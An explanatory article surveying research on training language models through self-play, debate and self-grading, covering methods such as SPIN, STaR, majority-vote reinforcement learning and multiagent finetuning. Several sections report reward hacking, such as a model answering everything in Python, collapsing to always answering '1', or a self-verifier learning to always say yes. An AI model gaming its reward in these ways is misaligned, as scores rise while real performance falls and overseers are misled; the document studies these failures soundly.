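# Training language models through debate and negotiation with each other, compared with single-model bootstrapping

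## What bootstrapping and multi-model self-play are

Bootstrapping and multi-model self-play are two ways of training a language model on text written by models rather than people. In bootstrapping, a model answers prompts, the answers are graded or filtered, and the same model trains on the results. In multi-model self-play, the reward for an answer also depends on the actions of another player, such as an opponent in a debate or a buyer who can walk away from a negotiation. Researchers use both approaches because expert-written training data is expensive and human feedback may carry less information once a model nears the level of its supervisors (Yang, Xerri et al., *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, 2026).

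### Policies, rewards and fine-tuning

A language model takes a prompt x and assigns a probability to every possible response y. It generates a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A model described this way is called a policy, written π(y|x). The numbers inside the network, called weights, determine these probabilities, and training changes the weights.

Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned general language from a large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply good responses, and training makes the model more likely to produce them. In reinforcement learning, the model instead makes its own attempts and receives a reward, which is a single number, and training makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. In a game or a conversation, the reward may come only at the end, after dozens of moves, so the method has to divide the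 credit among them.

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common method for training language models, samples a group of responses to one prompt and scores each by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. If every response earns the same reward, these differences are all zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

### The two loops

Bootstrapping has one policy and one quantity to raise:

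J(π) = E[r(x, y)]

E is the average over prompts x from a collection and responses y from the policy, and r is the grade. The grade may come from the model itself, a vote among its samples, or a fixed check such as a known answer or a set of code tests. Yang and colleagues also allow outside critics and reward models (models that score responses), as long as the loop runs without people. Developers usually subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from the original model's, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

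With two players there are two policies and two quantities:

J₁(π₁, π₂) = E[r₁(x, y₁, y₂)] and J₂(π₁, π₂) = E[r₂(x, y₁, y₂)]

Player 1 can raise J₁ only by changing π₁, but J₁ also changes when π₂ does. For example, a bargaining style that earns a lot from a timid buyer earns little once the buyer has learned to refuse. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2024) describes the environment as non-stationary from each player's point of view, because each player's task changes as the other learns, even though the rules stay the same.

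Two-player training still needs a grader to set r₁ and r₂, whether that is a judge, the rules of a bargaining task or a comparison with a known answer. A model that grades its own essay sees only the essay and may miss the same mistakes it missed when writing, whereas a debate judge also sees the best objection an opponent could find.

A fixed set of prompts also gets easier as the model improves, while a learning opponent gets harder. With fixed prompts, most groups of responses eventually become all correct, and those groups give GRPO no training signal. When one model plays both sides, *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) describes the result as an automatic curriculum, because every improvement in the policy also strengthens its opponent.

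A player whose only job is to make the other fail can set impossible tasks, though, so a harder opponent is not always more useful. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward that avoids this. Its model writes training environments as small programs and also learns to solve them. The reward for designing an environment is the solver's score with a hint minus its score without one. This is roughly zero for impossible environments, where the hint does not help, and zero for trivial ones, where the solver does not need it. With a 30-billion-parameter model, SPADE beat the strongest baseline with fixed environments by 5.3 points on average over eight benchmarks. The changing difficulty cannot explain all of that gain, because the designer also drew on documents from a pretraining corpus and a memory of earlier environments, both of which Liu and colleagues found critical.

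The loops also differ in where training can end. A single objective J has a maximum, and although training may never reach it, a better policy is always one with a higher J. Two players with two objectives generally have no policy pair that is best for both, so the natural stopping point is a game-theoretic equilibrium.

### Debate, negotiation and equilibrium

In game theory, a payoff is the reward a player receives at the end of an interaction. A game is zero-sum if the players' payoffs always add up to zero, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Any other game is general-sum.

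A judged debate is a zero-sum game in which two players argue for different answers and a judge picks a winner. If the first player wins with probability P, the second wins with probability 1 − P. These payoffs add up to one, but subtracting a half from each makes them add up to zero without changing what either player should do, so *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) treats the game as zero-sum. Researchers also use "debate" for a much less adversarial process, consensus debate, in which several models exchange answers, revise them and take a majority vote. The players in a consensus debate need not have opposed payoffs.

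Most negotiations are general-sum. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) gave people and bots a task in which two players divide some books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, and both score zero if they fail to agree. A good division can leave both players better off than a bad one, so they compete over the split but share an interest in reaching a deal.

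A player's best response is the policy that earns it the most against a given policy of the other player. When each policy is a best response to the other, neither player can gain by changing alone, and the pair is a Nash equilibrium. An equilibrium can still be worse for both players than another outcome. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Zhang and colleagues use, two suspects who both lie serve 2 years each, and two who both confess serve 7. If only one confesses, that suspect serves 1 year and the other serves 8. Confessing is the best response to either choice, so at equilibrium both confess and serve 7 years, although both would prefer 2. Two models that train to equilibrium in a general-sum game can end up with a similarly poor outcome.

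A different difficulty in zero-sum games is that training can cycle instead of settling. Rock-paper-scissors has an equilibrium, in which each player picks each move a third of the time, but a learner that always trains to beat its latest opponent can keep switching from rock to paper to scissors. The reward curve is little help in detecting this, because when one model plays both sides of a zero-sum game, its average payoff over the two sides stays at zero however well it plays. Only a test outside the game can show whether the model is improving.

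### From backgammon to dialogue

Self-play is much older than language models. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that learned backgammon by choosing the moves for both sides, starting with random weights and therefore random moves. Given only the raw position, a small network reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games. A later version with hand-made features added lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero also learned from scratch, and won 100 games to 0 against the earlier AlphaGo that had defeated a champion. In the same year, Lewis and colleagues applied the term "self-play" to dialogue in their work on negotiation bots. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano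 and Amodei, 2018) then proposed self-play between debaters in front of a human judge. In backgammon and Go, the rules determine the winner automatically and without error, an advantage that negotiation and debate lack to varying degrees.

### Four arrangements under one name

Researchers now use "self-play" loosely. Zhang and colleagues use it to mean a model's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) adds "co-evolving counterparts", which need not be copies. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) also includes a single model that writes and grades its own exercises, which is plain bootstrapping. The term "multi-model" can mislead too, because most of these experiments have only one set of weights. At least four arrangements go by these names, and they differ in which models learn and when.

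In the most common arrangement, one model plays two roles. A prompt sets the role, and the experience from both roles updates the same weights. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) gives several examples, including Absolute Zero, in which the model proposes problems and solves them, and SSR, a software-engineering system in which the model alternates between inserting bugs and fixing them.

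Liu and colleagues contrast the shared-weight systems with R-Zero and Tool-R0, which train two separate copies of the same base model, each for its own role, so that the copies can diverge.

A learner can also train against a frozen model. Lewis and colleagues described their method as self-play, but only one of their two bots learned during reinforcement learning. They kept the other as a fixed copy of the model they had trained to imitate people, because updating both bots made their language drift away from human English. With π₂ constant, J₁(π₁, π₂) depends on π₁ alone, so the learner is again maximising a single objective. It approaches a best response to one particular partner, which may do badly against anyone else. The same reasoning applies when a fixed model writes the problems and only the solver trains. *Search Self-play* (2025) criticises this arrangement because the problems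 cannot evolve along with the solver.

The remaining arrangement sets a model against its own earlier copy. The best-known example is SPIN (Self-Play Fine-Tuning), from Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. It starts from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning on human-written responses. In each round the current model, now frozen as the opponent π₀, writes its own response y′ to prompts from the human dataset. A new copy π then trains to tell the human response y from y′ by minimising

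ℓ( λ log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] − λ log[π(y′|x) / π₀(y′|x)] )

where ℓ(t) = log(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which shrinks as t grows, and λ is a positive constant. The loss falls when the new copy gives more probability to the human response, relative to the opponent, and less to the opponent's own response. At the end of the round the new copy becomes the next opponent.

Chen and colleagues tested SPIN on a 7-billion-parameter model, using 50,000 prompts from its earlier fine-tuning data. Over four rounds, the average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16, whereas further supervised training on the full original dataset added less than one point. The gain was 2.66 points in the first round and 1.32 in the second, then shrank towards zero. This slowdown is expected because SPIN has a fixed target, even though it has two players. Under the assumptions of their proof, training converges only when the model's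 responses have the same distribution as the human ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the human data therefore sets a ceiling on performance.

Progress toward that ceiling is not necessarily smooth, either. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SPACE*, found that SPIN's scores peaked at iteration 2 and then fell. They explain that when y′ is identical to y, the two terms in the formula cancel and the loss equals ℓ(0) = log 2 whatever the weights are, so training no longer has a direction. SPACE scores human and model responses separately, which prevents the cancellation, and its results stayed stable from round to round.

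### Language Self-Play as a borderline case

Single-model bootstrapping and multi-model self-play can be very similar. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) trains one small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, as both a Challenger that writes instructions and a Solver that answers them. The Solver writes several answers to each instruction q, and a separate, fixed reward model scores them. Their average score is V(q). GRPO-style training favours answers that score above V(q), while the Challenger receives −V(q), so it is rewarded for instructions that the Solver handles badly. In this form the game is zero-sum. A KL penalty discourages the Challenger from writing meaningless strings that merely confuse the Solver.

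The penalty was not always enough, and some runs decayed into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the Solver began answering most instructions in Python, whether or not code helped. This is reward hacking, in which the score rises without the work improving. To counter it, they added a quality score to both players' rewards. The frozen starting model produces this score by rating the instruction and answer together on seven yes-or-no criteria. If the score's average is V_Q(q), the Solver earns V + V_Q on average and the Challenger earns −V + V_Q. The sum is 2V_Q, which varies with the quality of the exchange, so the game is general-sum and both players gain from a clear instruction with a good answer. Kuba and colleagues report that training could then continue more or less indefinitely.

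The measured gains were modest. GPT-4o compared each trained model's responses with the starting model's on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of instruction following. The baseline win rate is about 33%, since the starting model wins, ties and loses equally often against itself. Language Self-Play won 40.6% of comparisons and its zero-sum version 40.1%, against 40.9% for ordinary GRPO on an existing dataset of instructions. Self-written instructions therefore worked about as well as collected ones, at least for this small model. Applied after GRPO, the full method raised the win rate from 40.9% to 43.1%, while the zero-sum version lowered it to 40.0%. Much of the improvement came from open-ended conversational prompts, and performance on another group of chatbot queries got worse. The experiment didn't include a version with an untrained Challenger, so it doesn't show how much the contest between the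 roles contributed.

This is multi-model self-play in its payoffs, since the Challenger's reward depends on the Solver's answers and the Solver's tasks come from the Challenger. Its components look much more like bootstrapping, because it uses one set of weights, a fixed scorer that rates each answer independently of rival answers, and a quality grade from a copy of the model made before training. Kuba and colleagues acknowledge that where no verifiable reward exists, the quality of the reward model limits how good the trained model can become.

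## Where a model that grades itself stops improving

The grader limits all bootstrapping, as the reward model limited Language Self-Play. A single model can learn from its own attempts for a long time when the grades come from known answers or working tests. When the model grades its own answers, accuracy usually rises at first and then levels off or falls. Whether a training run needs a second player therefore depends largely on what is available to grade the answers.

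### STaR and the use of known answers

Zelikman and colleagues introduced an influential early version of the loop in *STaR* (2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner. It needs a dataset of questions and correct answers, but no worked solutions. Each round has four steps, which *EpiCaR* (2026) sets out as follows:

1. The model reads a few worked examples, then writes a chain of reasoning (a rationale) and an answer for each question.
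2. Only the rationales that end in the correct answer stay in the training data.
3. For each question it got wrong, the model receives the correct answer as a hint and writes a rationale that leads to it.
4. Fine-tuning on both sets of rationales produces the model for the next round.

The filter checks only the answer, not the reasoning. On a yes-or-no question, a model that guesses will pass half the time, so many poor rationales get through. Zelikman and colleagues reported this problem but did not solve it. The loop also needs a model that already performs above chance, and GPT-2 could not bootstrap even on arithmetic. *EpiCaR* reports that STaR also often damages calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

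### The generation-verification gap

Without known answers, the model has to supply the filter too. That can help only if it judges answers better than it produces them, a difference known as the generation-verification gap. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, define it by comparing two accuracies. Let y* be the correct answer to a prompt, and let f be any rule that picks one response out of n samples:

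Acc_gen = P(y = y*) for a single sample y

Acc_ver(n) = P(f(y₁, …, yₙ) = y*)

The gap is positive when Acc_ver(n) is larger than Acc_gen. Training the model to produce the responses that f picks can then raise its accuracy on a single attempt. *Mind the Gap* (2024) uses a more general definition, in which the verifier gives each response a weight and the gap is the resulting rise in average quality. The gap has to narrow as the model improves. A generator that is 99% accurate can gain at most 0.01 in accuracy, and its remaining mistakes are likely to be so subtle that only a very strong verifier would catch them.

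The size of the gap also depends on the task. Integrating a function can be difficult, but checking a proposed answer takes only a numerical comparison at a few points. By contrast, a model that doesn't know a fact may have no other way to check it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes that an earlier evaluation of Qwen-2 found no gap on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Its own experiments with synthetic facts found a robust gap, but only within a certain range of exposure to the facts during training. A developer who plans to rely on self-grading would therefore need to measure the gap on the intended task.

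### What a majority vote does to one question

The simplest choice for f is a majority vote among the model's own samples. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of five independent samples is right with probability p. The majority is right whenever at least three samples are:

P(majority right) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

A model that is right 60% of the time gets a correct majority 68% of the time, so the vote is more reliable than a single answer. A model that is right 40% of the time gets a correct majority 32% of the time, and training on the vote reinforces its errors. If each round brought the model's accuracy to the level of its previous votes, the first model would go from 60% to 68%, 81% and 95%, and the second from 40% to 32%, 19% and 5%. Agreement among the samples rises in both cases, so the reward does not show whether the model is improving.

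*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the unsupervised kind replaces the known answers with signals that need no human labels. With a KL penalty of strength β, the policy that maximises the vote reward multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). A single training step moves the model only part of the way to that policy, but as long as the majority answer stays the same and each step makes it more likely, its probability converges to 1, whether or not it is correct.

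He and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, this time rewarding confidence instead of agreement. After 100 passes over each problem, the model's most likely answer had changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model had only become more confident in its original answer.

### Early gains on many questions

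Vote training on a large set of problems works much better at first than the one-question example suggests. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning, using 16 problems per step and 32 responses per problem. A response earned a reward of 1 if its answer matched the majority answer and 0 otherwise. They compared this with ordinary training on true answers, using three training sets, and tested on competition problems outside those sets. At its best, vote training roughly doubled the starting model's accuracy. It matched training on true answers when the problems came from MATH or past AIME competitions, two standard sources. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, its final accuracy was about 75% of that reached by training on true answers.

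*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) attributes these gains to the way training combines problems, which can offset a wrong vote's tendency to strengthen a wrong answer. Each training step adds up the gradients from a whole batch of problems, where a problem's gradient is the direction in which it would move the model's weights. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, and the other problems accounted for almost all of it. In the first batch of one run, the majority vote was wrong on 76 problems, but the combined update still made a correct answer more likely on 82% of them.

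This works because the errors are mostly unrelated. When N errors point in random directions, their sum grows only as √N, while the useful part of the update, which many problems share, grows as N. Wilson and colleagues tested this explanation by corrupting true labels and measuring the cosine between the resulting update and the correct one, where 1 means the same direction. Flipping about 20% of the labels at random left the cosine at 1, within sampling error. Flipping the same share by a single rule based on response length lowered it to 0.29. When the rule flipped about 31% of the labels, the cosine was negative, so the update pointed away from the correct direction.

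The one-question example holds for a question in isolation, but with many varied questions, the error rate matters less than whether the errors have something in common. Vote training can correct wrong majorities on problems outside the training set. The starting model's majority answer was wrong on 66 difficult held-out problems, and after 20 training steps the majority was correct on 13 of them.

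### Collapse

Shafayat and colleagues found that the gains on DAPO did not last. Accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while a model trained on true answers kept improving. The vote reward jumped as accuracy fell. After 1,200 steps the model answered every problem with the number 1, surrounded by incoherent text. This is reward hacking, since a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself and earns the maximum reward. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO.

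Better settings seem only to delay the collapse. He et al. tested five kinds of self-generated reward and tuned the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples. Under nearly all settings, the models eventually got worse, and the most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps. How a run failed depended on the reward. Rewarding the total probability of a response led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low entropy (low uncertainty about each next token) led to repetitive text.

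A habit such as always answering 1 is a shared error that does not cancel. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) explains that a change that shifts all answers the same way increases the vote reward on every problem at once, while a change that helps with one problem increases it only on that problem. In the paper's experiments, removing the shared direction from the model's output prevented collapse, and putting it back made collapse return. The reward for a shared bias grows with the number of problems, which fits earlier results the paper cites, in which training was stable on 128 problems or fewer but consistently led to reward hacking on 512 or more.

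These findings are compatible with the cancellation that Wilson and colleagues measured, because the runs in that study were short. Even over nine consecutive steps, the errors built up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. A small shared component in the errors could go unnoticed for hundreds of steps and still determine the outcome of the run.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. The first was to stop training at the peak, which they could locate with true answers for only 1% of the problems. The second was to train only on the easiest third of DAPO, where the model stayed stable for three full passes. They could choose these problems without labels, by how strongly the samples agreed. The third was to take the votes once, from the starting model, and keep them fixed. This prevented the collapse and gave similar accuracy in their runs. However, fixed votes cannot improve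 as the model does, and Wilson and colleagues found that votes from a frozen model reproduce much less of the correct update than fresh ones.

### The remaining distance to true labels

Even when training on a model's own votes stays stable, the model usually ends up less accurate than one trained on true labels. Wilson and colleagues compared the two methods on the MATH-500 benchmark. Twenty steps of training on votes raised the accuracy of the model's majority answer across 64 samples from 74.7% to 77.2%, while the same number of steps with true labels raised it to 84.5%. In a separate test, larger batches did not close the gap.

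Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, measured the gap for models that judge their own answers instead of voting on them. They used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which every character either always lies or always tells the truth, so each puzzle has one checkable solution. A 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model wrote several solutions to each puzzle, then judged each solution several times as correct or incorrect. The researchers paired accepted solutions with rejected ones, using only those with clear verdicts, and trained the model to prefer the accepted solution in each pair.

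One round of training with self-grading on puzzles with two or three characters raised accuracy from 31.0% to 40.7% on a test with two to eight characters. The same round with true labels reached 46.6%. Adding a second stage on puzzles with four or five characters raised accuracy to 44.8% with self-grading and 53.3% with true labels, so the difference grew from about 6 points to 8.5. A run that used self-grading in the first stage and true labels only in the second also reached 53.3%, so in this experiment true labels mattered most on the harder problems.

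The most successful self-graded run used a kind of dialogue. Qi and colleagues had a model criticise and revise its own wrong solutions, then trained it on the pairs in which a revision turned a rejected solution into an accepted one. The 12-billion-parameter model rose from 47.5% to 52.8%, almost equal to the 53.6% it reached with true labels, but the 1-billion-parameter model did not improve. A capable model can therefore sometimes act as its own critic, without a second model or a separately rewarded opponent.

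That result was an exception. On more open-ended training problems, a single round of self-grading raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score on MATH-500 only from 75.8% to 77.4%. Qi and colleagues also found that self-grading barely changed the share of puzzles the model could solve at least once in 32 attempts. It mostly made the model more likely to find solutions on the first attempt that it could already find with more attempts.

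### When the verifier learns to say yes

In the puzzle experiments, the model finished grading before each round of training began. If grading and training happen together with one set of weights, the grader changes along with the writer. The objective becomes

J(θ) = E[r_θ(x, y)]

where θ stands for the weights, which now determine both the response y and its grade r_θ. Training can raise J by improving the responses or by making the grades more generous.

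Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, observed the second outcome and named it "always-yes collapse". They trained Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to follow instructions such as length limits and required keywords. A checklist broke each prompt into separate requirements, and the reward was the share that the verifier marked as satisfied. They measured real performance on IFEval, a benchmark that checks such instructions with fixed rules.

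| Verifier during training | Training steps | IFEval score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 73.9 |
| The model itself, shared weights | 400 | 55.1 |
| The model itself, shared weights with safeguards | 100 | 77.0 |
| Frozen copy of the starting model | 200 | 73.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 500 | 84.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 500 | 85.0 |
| Fixed rules | 500 | 88.9 |

Dash and colleagues give two reasons for the collapse. First, the writer and grader share weights, so training can inflate the grades, as the formula shows. Second, the model tends to be overconfident about the kinds of response it finds easiest to write, so it misgrades the same responses it gets wrong. To guard against this, they averaged eight verdicts per requirement, penalised "yes" verdicts on responses that had failed overall, and trained the verifier on labelled examples. Some of those labels came from outside the loop,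 so the modest rise to 77.0% did not come from self-training alone.

The frozen copy is the most useful row for deciding whether to add a second model. Freezing the verifier removes the incentive to inflate grades, and the score neither fell nor rose. It didn't rise because the copy's judgement was no better than that of the model it graded. With GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, the score had already reached 84.0% by step 200, so the frozen copy's shorter run doesn't explain the difference. Separate weights were enough to protect against collapse, but the score rose only when the verifier was also more capable. Both GPT-OSS models are much larger than the model in training, so the experiment can't show whether a different model of similar ability would have been enough.

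### A formal limit, and whether a second model escapes it

These failures raise the question of whether a good enough automatic grader could avoid them all. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no grader can be perfect in full generality. The proof treats the current model p and a proposed replacement q as computer programs. A program's true score J is 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 on a fixed input, and 0 otherwise. The grader is a gate V(p, q) that must always finish and either accept or reject q. It is sound if it accepts only real improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them.

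No gate can accept every improvement and reject everything else. Suppose the current program p scores 0, and its proposed replacement q contains a copy of the gate. q runs V(p, q), then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate has therefore either accepted a program no better than p or rejected an improvement. A standard theorem of computability guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. A randomized gate fails too, even if it is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time.

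The proof relies on strong assumptions. Programs can run for any length of time, the replacement's behaviour can depend on the gate's decision, and the gate has to be right about every possible program. Satisfying one requirement alone is easy. For instance, a gate that rejects everything is sound. The result does not imply that self-improvement fails in practice. If a developer limits the running time and the number of proposals, the gate can test every proposal, and its decisions are then sound and complete for the time-limited score.

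A time-limited score can still mislead. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates, each of which makes the program solve one more task quickly but stop solving another that it had solved slowly. With ten tasks, the score under the time limit rises from 0 to 5 over five updates, while the number of tasks the program can solve given enough time falls from 10 to 5. The example does not involve any attempt to fool the gate. It resembles the training failures above more closely than the impossibility proof does, because the measured score rises while the real one falls.

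The theorem also applies when a second model reviews the first. Moser and colleagues show that a proposer, a reviewer and the rules for their interaction can be rewritten as one larger program, which is subject to the same argument. The argument only requires that the proposer can predict the reviewer's decision, by asking, learning from past verdicts or reading the reviewer's comments. Players in a judged debate learn from past verdicts by design. The construction fails if the proposer gets no information about the gate, but then the verdicts cannot serve as a training reward. The theorem also does not cover gates that consult a person. Since the theorem gives no reason to prefer two players over one, the choice has to depend on how well each arrangement finds errors in practice.

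### When an outside check is available

A reliable check from outside the model removes much of the problem. He and colleagues point out that a compiler or proof checker does not become less accurate as the model's answers get more sophisticated. The model can also generate any number of attempts, since checking them takes little compute. In their experiments, rewards based on easy-to-run checks kept producing gains without the collapse that followed self-generated rewards.

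*JURY-RL* (2026) combines an external check with the model's own votes. A majority vote selects one candidate answer to each mathematics problem, and a verifier that uses the proof language Lean then decides the reward. A wrong answer therefore no longer earns a reward just for being popular. Voting also takes much less compute than verification, and it leaves only one candidate per problem to verify.

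For problems like these, a single model with a good checker is the simpler choice, and a second player is worth adding only if it helps in some other way, such as by supplying harder problems. Many tasks, including judging a policy argument or a long plan, have no such checker. The case for a second player is strongest there, provided it doesn't miss the same errors as the first model. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, warn that when one model family supplies the proposals, the targets and the judgements, a rising score may reflect only growing agreement within that family.

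## Training on debates that end in a vote

The easiest second player to obtain is another copy of the same model. When several copies hold a consensus debate, their final vote can label training data just as a vote among independent samples can, so this is the smallest step away from bootstrapping. Unlike independent samples, the copies influence each other before they vote, and their transcripts include examples of a model reading other solutions and then correcting its own.

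### Multiagent finetuning

Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multiagent Finetuning*, trained groups of models on such debates without using any true answers. They copy a base model six times to get three generators, which write the first answers, and three critics, which revise them. Each copy has its own weights. A round of training has five steps:

1. Each generator answers every training question.
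2. Each critic reads a summary of the other debaters' answers and writes a new answer.
3. A majority vote among the final answers produces a label, ŷ.
4. Each generator trains on those of its own first answers that match ŷ.
5. Each critic trains on the transcripts in which its own final answer matches ŷ.

The training method is supervised fine-tuning, and the updated models hold the next round of debates. The training set for critic n combines two kinds of transcript:

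Dₙ = w Dₙ⁻ + (1 − w) Dₙ⁺

Dₙ⁻ contains debates that started with a different answer and ended with ŷ, the majority's answer. Dₙ⁺ contains debates that started and ended with ŷ. The developer chooses w, the share of the critic's training data that comes from Dₙ⁻. A critic trained only on Dₙ⁺ would see no corrections, while one trained only on Dₙ⁻ might learn to change every answer it reads. Because any move to the majority's answer counts as a correction, a transcript in which the group persuades a debater to abandon a right answer still enters Dₙ⁻ as a success.

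Because each generator trains on its own answers, small differences between the copies can grow. Subramaniam and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model whose skills on three topics add up to 1. Training multiplies each skill by one plus its current value, then rescales the total to 1. Skills of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 become about 0.42, 0.29 and 0.29, and over many rounds the model specialises in the first topic. However, the toy model doesn't ensure that a group covers every topic. If three models each specialise in one of the three topics at random, they cover all three only two times in nine.

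### Results over five rounds

The experiments used 500 training problems and 500 test problems. Three debaters answered each problem, then had one round to revise their answers. The problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, came from the easiest three of its five levels. On these, the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter Phi-3 rose from 58.8% after one round of training to 66.0% after five, and that of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral rose from 22.5% to 28.2%. When a single model trained on all the debates instead, its accuracy peaked after the first round of training and then fell.

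Subramaniam and colleagues attribute this fall to a loss of diversity, which they measured in four ways:

- how different the debaters' responses look to a separate text-encoding model;
- how many debaters end with an answer other than the majority's;
- the KL divergence between the debaters' responses, as estimated by another language model;
- how improbable one critic finds the other critics' responses.

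Text differences and disagreement both dropped sharply over the five rounds with a single trained model, but held steady with separate models. The separately trained critics also assigned increasingly low probability to each other's responses.

Some of these comparisons are fairer than others. In the single-model version, the same model writes the responses and rates how improbable they are, so a low score is almost guaranteed. The text comparison covers only responses that agree with the vote, so it captures variety in method and wording but not in answers. Disagreement about the answer is more informative, because a vote can correct an error only if most debaters don't share it.

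### How much the separate models contributed

The trained system differs from the starting model in several ways at once. It has learned from debates, it debates again at test time, and it has six sets of weights. Results for Phi-3 on MATH after one round of training help to separate these effects:

| System | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Starting model, one answer | 45.6 |
| Starting model, vote over three answers | 47.2 |
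| Starting model, debate | 53.4 |
| One model trained on debates, one answer | 50.2 |
| One model trained on debates, debate | 56.8 |
| Separate generators and critics, debate | 58.8 |

Debating at test time improves the score much more than using separate weights does. The trained single model gains 6.6 points from debating, and splitting it into specialised models adds only 2.0. Each of the last two scores has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so their difference has a standard error of roughly 3.1 if they are independent. One round on Phi-3 is therefore no evidence that separate models help. Comparing the two systems problem by problem would be more precise, since both answered the same 500 questions.

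The wider pattern is more favourable to separate models, which also came out ahead with GPT-3.5, Mistral and LLaMA-3, and on arithmetic and grade-school word problems as well as MATH. They led in all twelve comparisons, by 0.6 to 5.0 points. After five rounds, Phi-3's 66.0% is about 9 points above the single model's first-round score, far more than the standard errors can explain. However, only two models went through all five rounds.

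The trained system also uses more computing power for each question, because it generates six answers plus summaries, while the voting baseline uses only three answers. Subramaniam and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs substantially more computation in both training and use, and suggest training one model to imitate the whole debate.

### Other ways to learn from a debate

Two later methods produce a single model but, like multiagent finetuning, take their labels from the vote. They are Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment (MACA), from *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2025), and *Debate, Train, Evolve* (DTE) (Srivastava, Bi and colleagues, 2025). Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning (SDRL), from *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), and *MADA-RL* (Pulici, Chu and colleagues, 2026) use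 true answers instead and teach models to make better use of what they read in a debate.

| Method | What training favours | True answers? | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiagent finetuning | Responses that match the vote | No | Three generators, three critics |
| MACA | Majority responses over minority ones | No | One model |
| DTE | Matching the vote, with correct format and brevity | No | One model |
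| SDRL | Correct answers, both before and after reading two solutions | Yes | One model |
| MADA-RL | Correct and brief answers, with critics scored relative to the generators | Yes | Three generator and three critic adapters |

In **MACA**, three copies of a model debate for two rounds, and a vote divides their final responses into a majority and a minority. The most successful versions train the model on the contrast between the two groups. One of these uses direct preference optimization (DPO), whose loss has the same form as SPIN's, with a majority response in place of the human one and a minority response in place of the model's own. This version raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score on MATH from 22.9% to 46.0% when the model answered alone, and from 32.8% to 59.7% when its copies debated.

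Samanta and colleagues also tested whether the debate mattered. They used DPO to train four models on a vote among the debaters' first answers, and compared them with models trained on the vote after the debate. The debate version gained more in all eight comparisons on MATH and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama on MATH, the gains were 17.1 points with debate and 3.7 without. This is the most direct evidence that debates make better training data than votes alone, but the comparison changes several things at once. The debate version also included the other copies' solutions in its training prompts, and its labels came from a second set of responses that the plain vote did not have.

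Some of MACA's larger gains started from low scores. The main experiments limited responses to 256 tokens, and the smallest model often failed to give a readable answer. Its score on GPQA, a science exam that normally has four choices per question, rose from 0.5% to 16.8%, still below the 25% expected from guessing. Samanta and colleagues report that the improvements persisted without the token limit, and attribute most of them to better reasoning.

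**DTE** turns the vote into a reward for GRPO. If ŷ is the answer the debate settled on, a response y with |y| tokens earns

r(y) = 2·[y gives ŷ] + 0.5·[y has the right format] + 0.5·e^(−|y|/120)

where each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Srivastava and colleagues trained six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. On GSM-Plus, a harder version of GSM8K, average accuracy was 57.6% for the original models, 64.1% for three-way debates and 66.5% for the trained models answering alone. One model can therefore absorb the benefit of a debate and even exceed it, at a fraction of the cost per question. The main comparisons didn't include a model trained on plain votes, so the size of debate's own contribution is unclear.

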